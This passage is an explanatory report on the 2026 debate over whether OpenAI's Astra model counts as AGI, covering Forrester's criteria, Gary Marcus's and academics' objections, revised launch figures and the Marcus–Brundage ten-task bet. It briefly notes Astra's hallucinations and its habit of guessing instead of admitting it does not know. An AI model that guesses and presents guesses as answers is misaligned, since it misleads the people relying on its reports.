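The research firm Forrester was one of the few outsiders to agree that AGI had arrived. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, two of its analysts applied criteria that the firm had published in August 2025, whereas Brockman and Huang had not applied any published criteria. Forrester defined AGI as software that can act on its own in pursuit of goals in different domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to develop in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent.

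Forrester thought Astra clearly passed on building tools, because it had written its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3, but only just passed on learning, because it didn't retain what it learned after a run ended. Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg", because models can clarify a user's goals by asking questions, "if unreliably", but can't adapt to somebody's preferences over months as a colleague would.

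The analysts deserve credit for stating their criteria in advance, but those criteria don't fit together well. The definition requires a system to act autonomously in different domains, while the first stage requires it only to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A good deal of narrow software might meet the second standard. The evidence on tools also comes from a separate experiment in which Astra could run its own code, not from the runs that scored 62.7% and 99.9%. Forrester's "competent" requires much less than the Competent level on Google DeepMind's scale, which compares a system with skilled adults. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on AI, and the post ends by inviting clients to book a session.

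Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, but said it didn't meet the conventional definitions of AGI and that good benchmark results didn't show it could handle the full range of things people do.

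The academics whom Information Age interviewed were also unconvinced. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only part of intelligence. He confidently predicted that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at. Anyone with access to Astra can test this prediction. Google DeepMind's exam of simple questions suggests that he is probably right, particularly about questions involving pictures.

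Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubted that anyone could settle the question. She didn't think Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, that is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to answer no. But it counts more against Brockman and Huang, since they were the ones making a claim.

*Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that the company had changed five figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test. Vincent Sunn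 Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should explain any changes.

The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6% at maximum reasoning and 99.9% two settings lower. OpenAI apparently replaced the first result with the slightly better one. This makes little difference at 99%, but the same practice could make a model look considerably better on a test where its scores vary more.

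### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to the list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, drew up for a bet in December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if AI manages eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

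Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks. They describe four of the tasks as what might be expected of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The judges have not yet had to rule, so the last column of the table is only a rough reading of the evidence.

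| Task | Human level | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | No direct test |
| 2. Reliably answer questions about a new novel's plot, characters and motives | Ordinary adult | Promising: Astra can find details in very long texts |
| 3. Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Unclear: hallucination is rarer but persists |
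| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Close: ARC-AGI-3, though its games are simple |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Unclear: mainly praise from a company that builds legal AI |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | Expert | Doubtful: 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no help | Most proficient | No direct test |
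| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no help | Most proficient | No direct test |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no help | Most proficient | Arguable: AI proofs of famous conjectures |
| 10. Turn arbitrary proofs into a form a computer can check | Most proficient | Close: Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof |

On this evidence, AI has probably met or nearly met two to four of the tasks, and nobody has shown that it meets eight. If judges decide that AI can write neither prize-worthy books nor prize-worthy screenplays, it has to pass every other task to reach eight. An early Metaculus forecast on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but most of the advances described here came later.

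Six of the tasks demand reliability, with phrases such as "without hallucinating any cases" or "bug-free". Unlike Marcus's letter to Musk, the bet sets a figure for reliability, but only for the last task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt questioned how that task was set up, Marcus and Brundage specified that a system should convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. A system would need to succeed on about 97% of such papers to have a 50% chance of passing, and on about 99.5% to have a 90% chance.

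Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but then judged Astra by the ten tasks. The dates don't support this, since the list of tasks is almost a year older than the definition and 20 months older than Astra. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Roytburg's article treats them as a practical version of what a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system could fail the four hardest tasks, which would lose Brundage the bet, and still match an ordinary educated person on the rest of the list.

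### After September

Later models have not settled the dispute. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet Epoch AI's standard for everyday work. In November, Mollick and Legg both thought AGI was close, but neither thought it had arrived.

### How the two disputes differ

In 2025, critics could answer Cowen by pointing to problems that o3 got wrong and most people get right. In 2026, Astra did well on the most prominent test of that kind, and critics had to argue about harnesses, definitions and the messiness of real work. Their case was harder to make but not necessarily weaker, because Astra's poor scores on office tasks and its habit of guessing arguably matter more to whether people can rely on it than o3's failure at visual puzzles did.

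Cowen, who declared AGI in 2025, was an outside commentator and conceded the errors within a day. Brockman and Huang, who declared it in 2026, had far more to gain, and neither discussed how often Astra is wrong. None of the three offered a definition precise enough to test.

For the same reason, more benchmark results would not have ended either dispute. People who hold the four main views of AGI can accept all of Astra's scores and still reach different conclusions, because different evidence matters to them. In the table, the economic view uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which includes the word "autonomous". Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI designed Astra to wait for the user's input before consequential decisions, which bears on whether it meets that part of the definition.

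| View | Is Astra an AGI? | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has arrived, mistakes included | Yes, but so were earlier LLMs. Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as dating AGI to when models "started to have language" | The range of tasks it can attempt with some competence, including unfamiliar games |
| An AGI must be reliably correct | No, according to Marcus. The published scores mostly show Astra at its best | Repeated attempts at easy questions, and how often it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know |
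| AGI comes in degrees | Nearer to AGI than earlier OpenAI models, but almost certainly below the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require | A full profile of its abilities, especially long-term memory and hallucination, which nobody has published for Astra |
| Economic results should decide, or people should drop the term | Not by the Charter's definition. For those who would drop the term, the question isn't worth asking | Whether it can do most jobs better than people without supervision. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench suggests that it can't yet |
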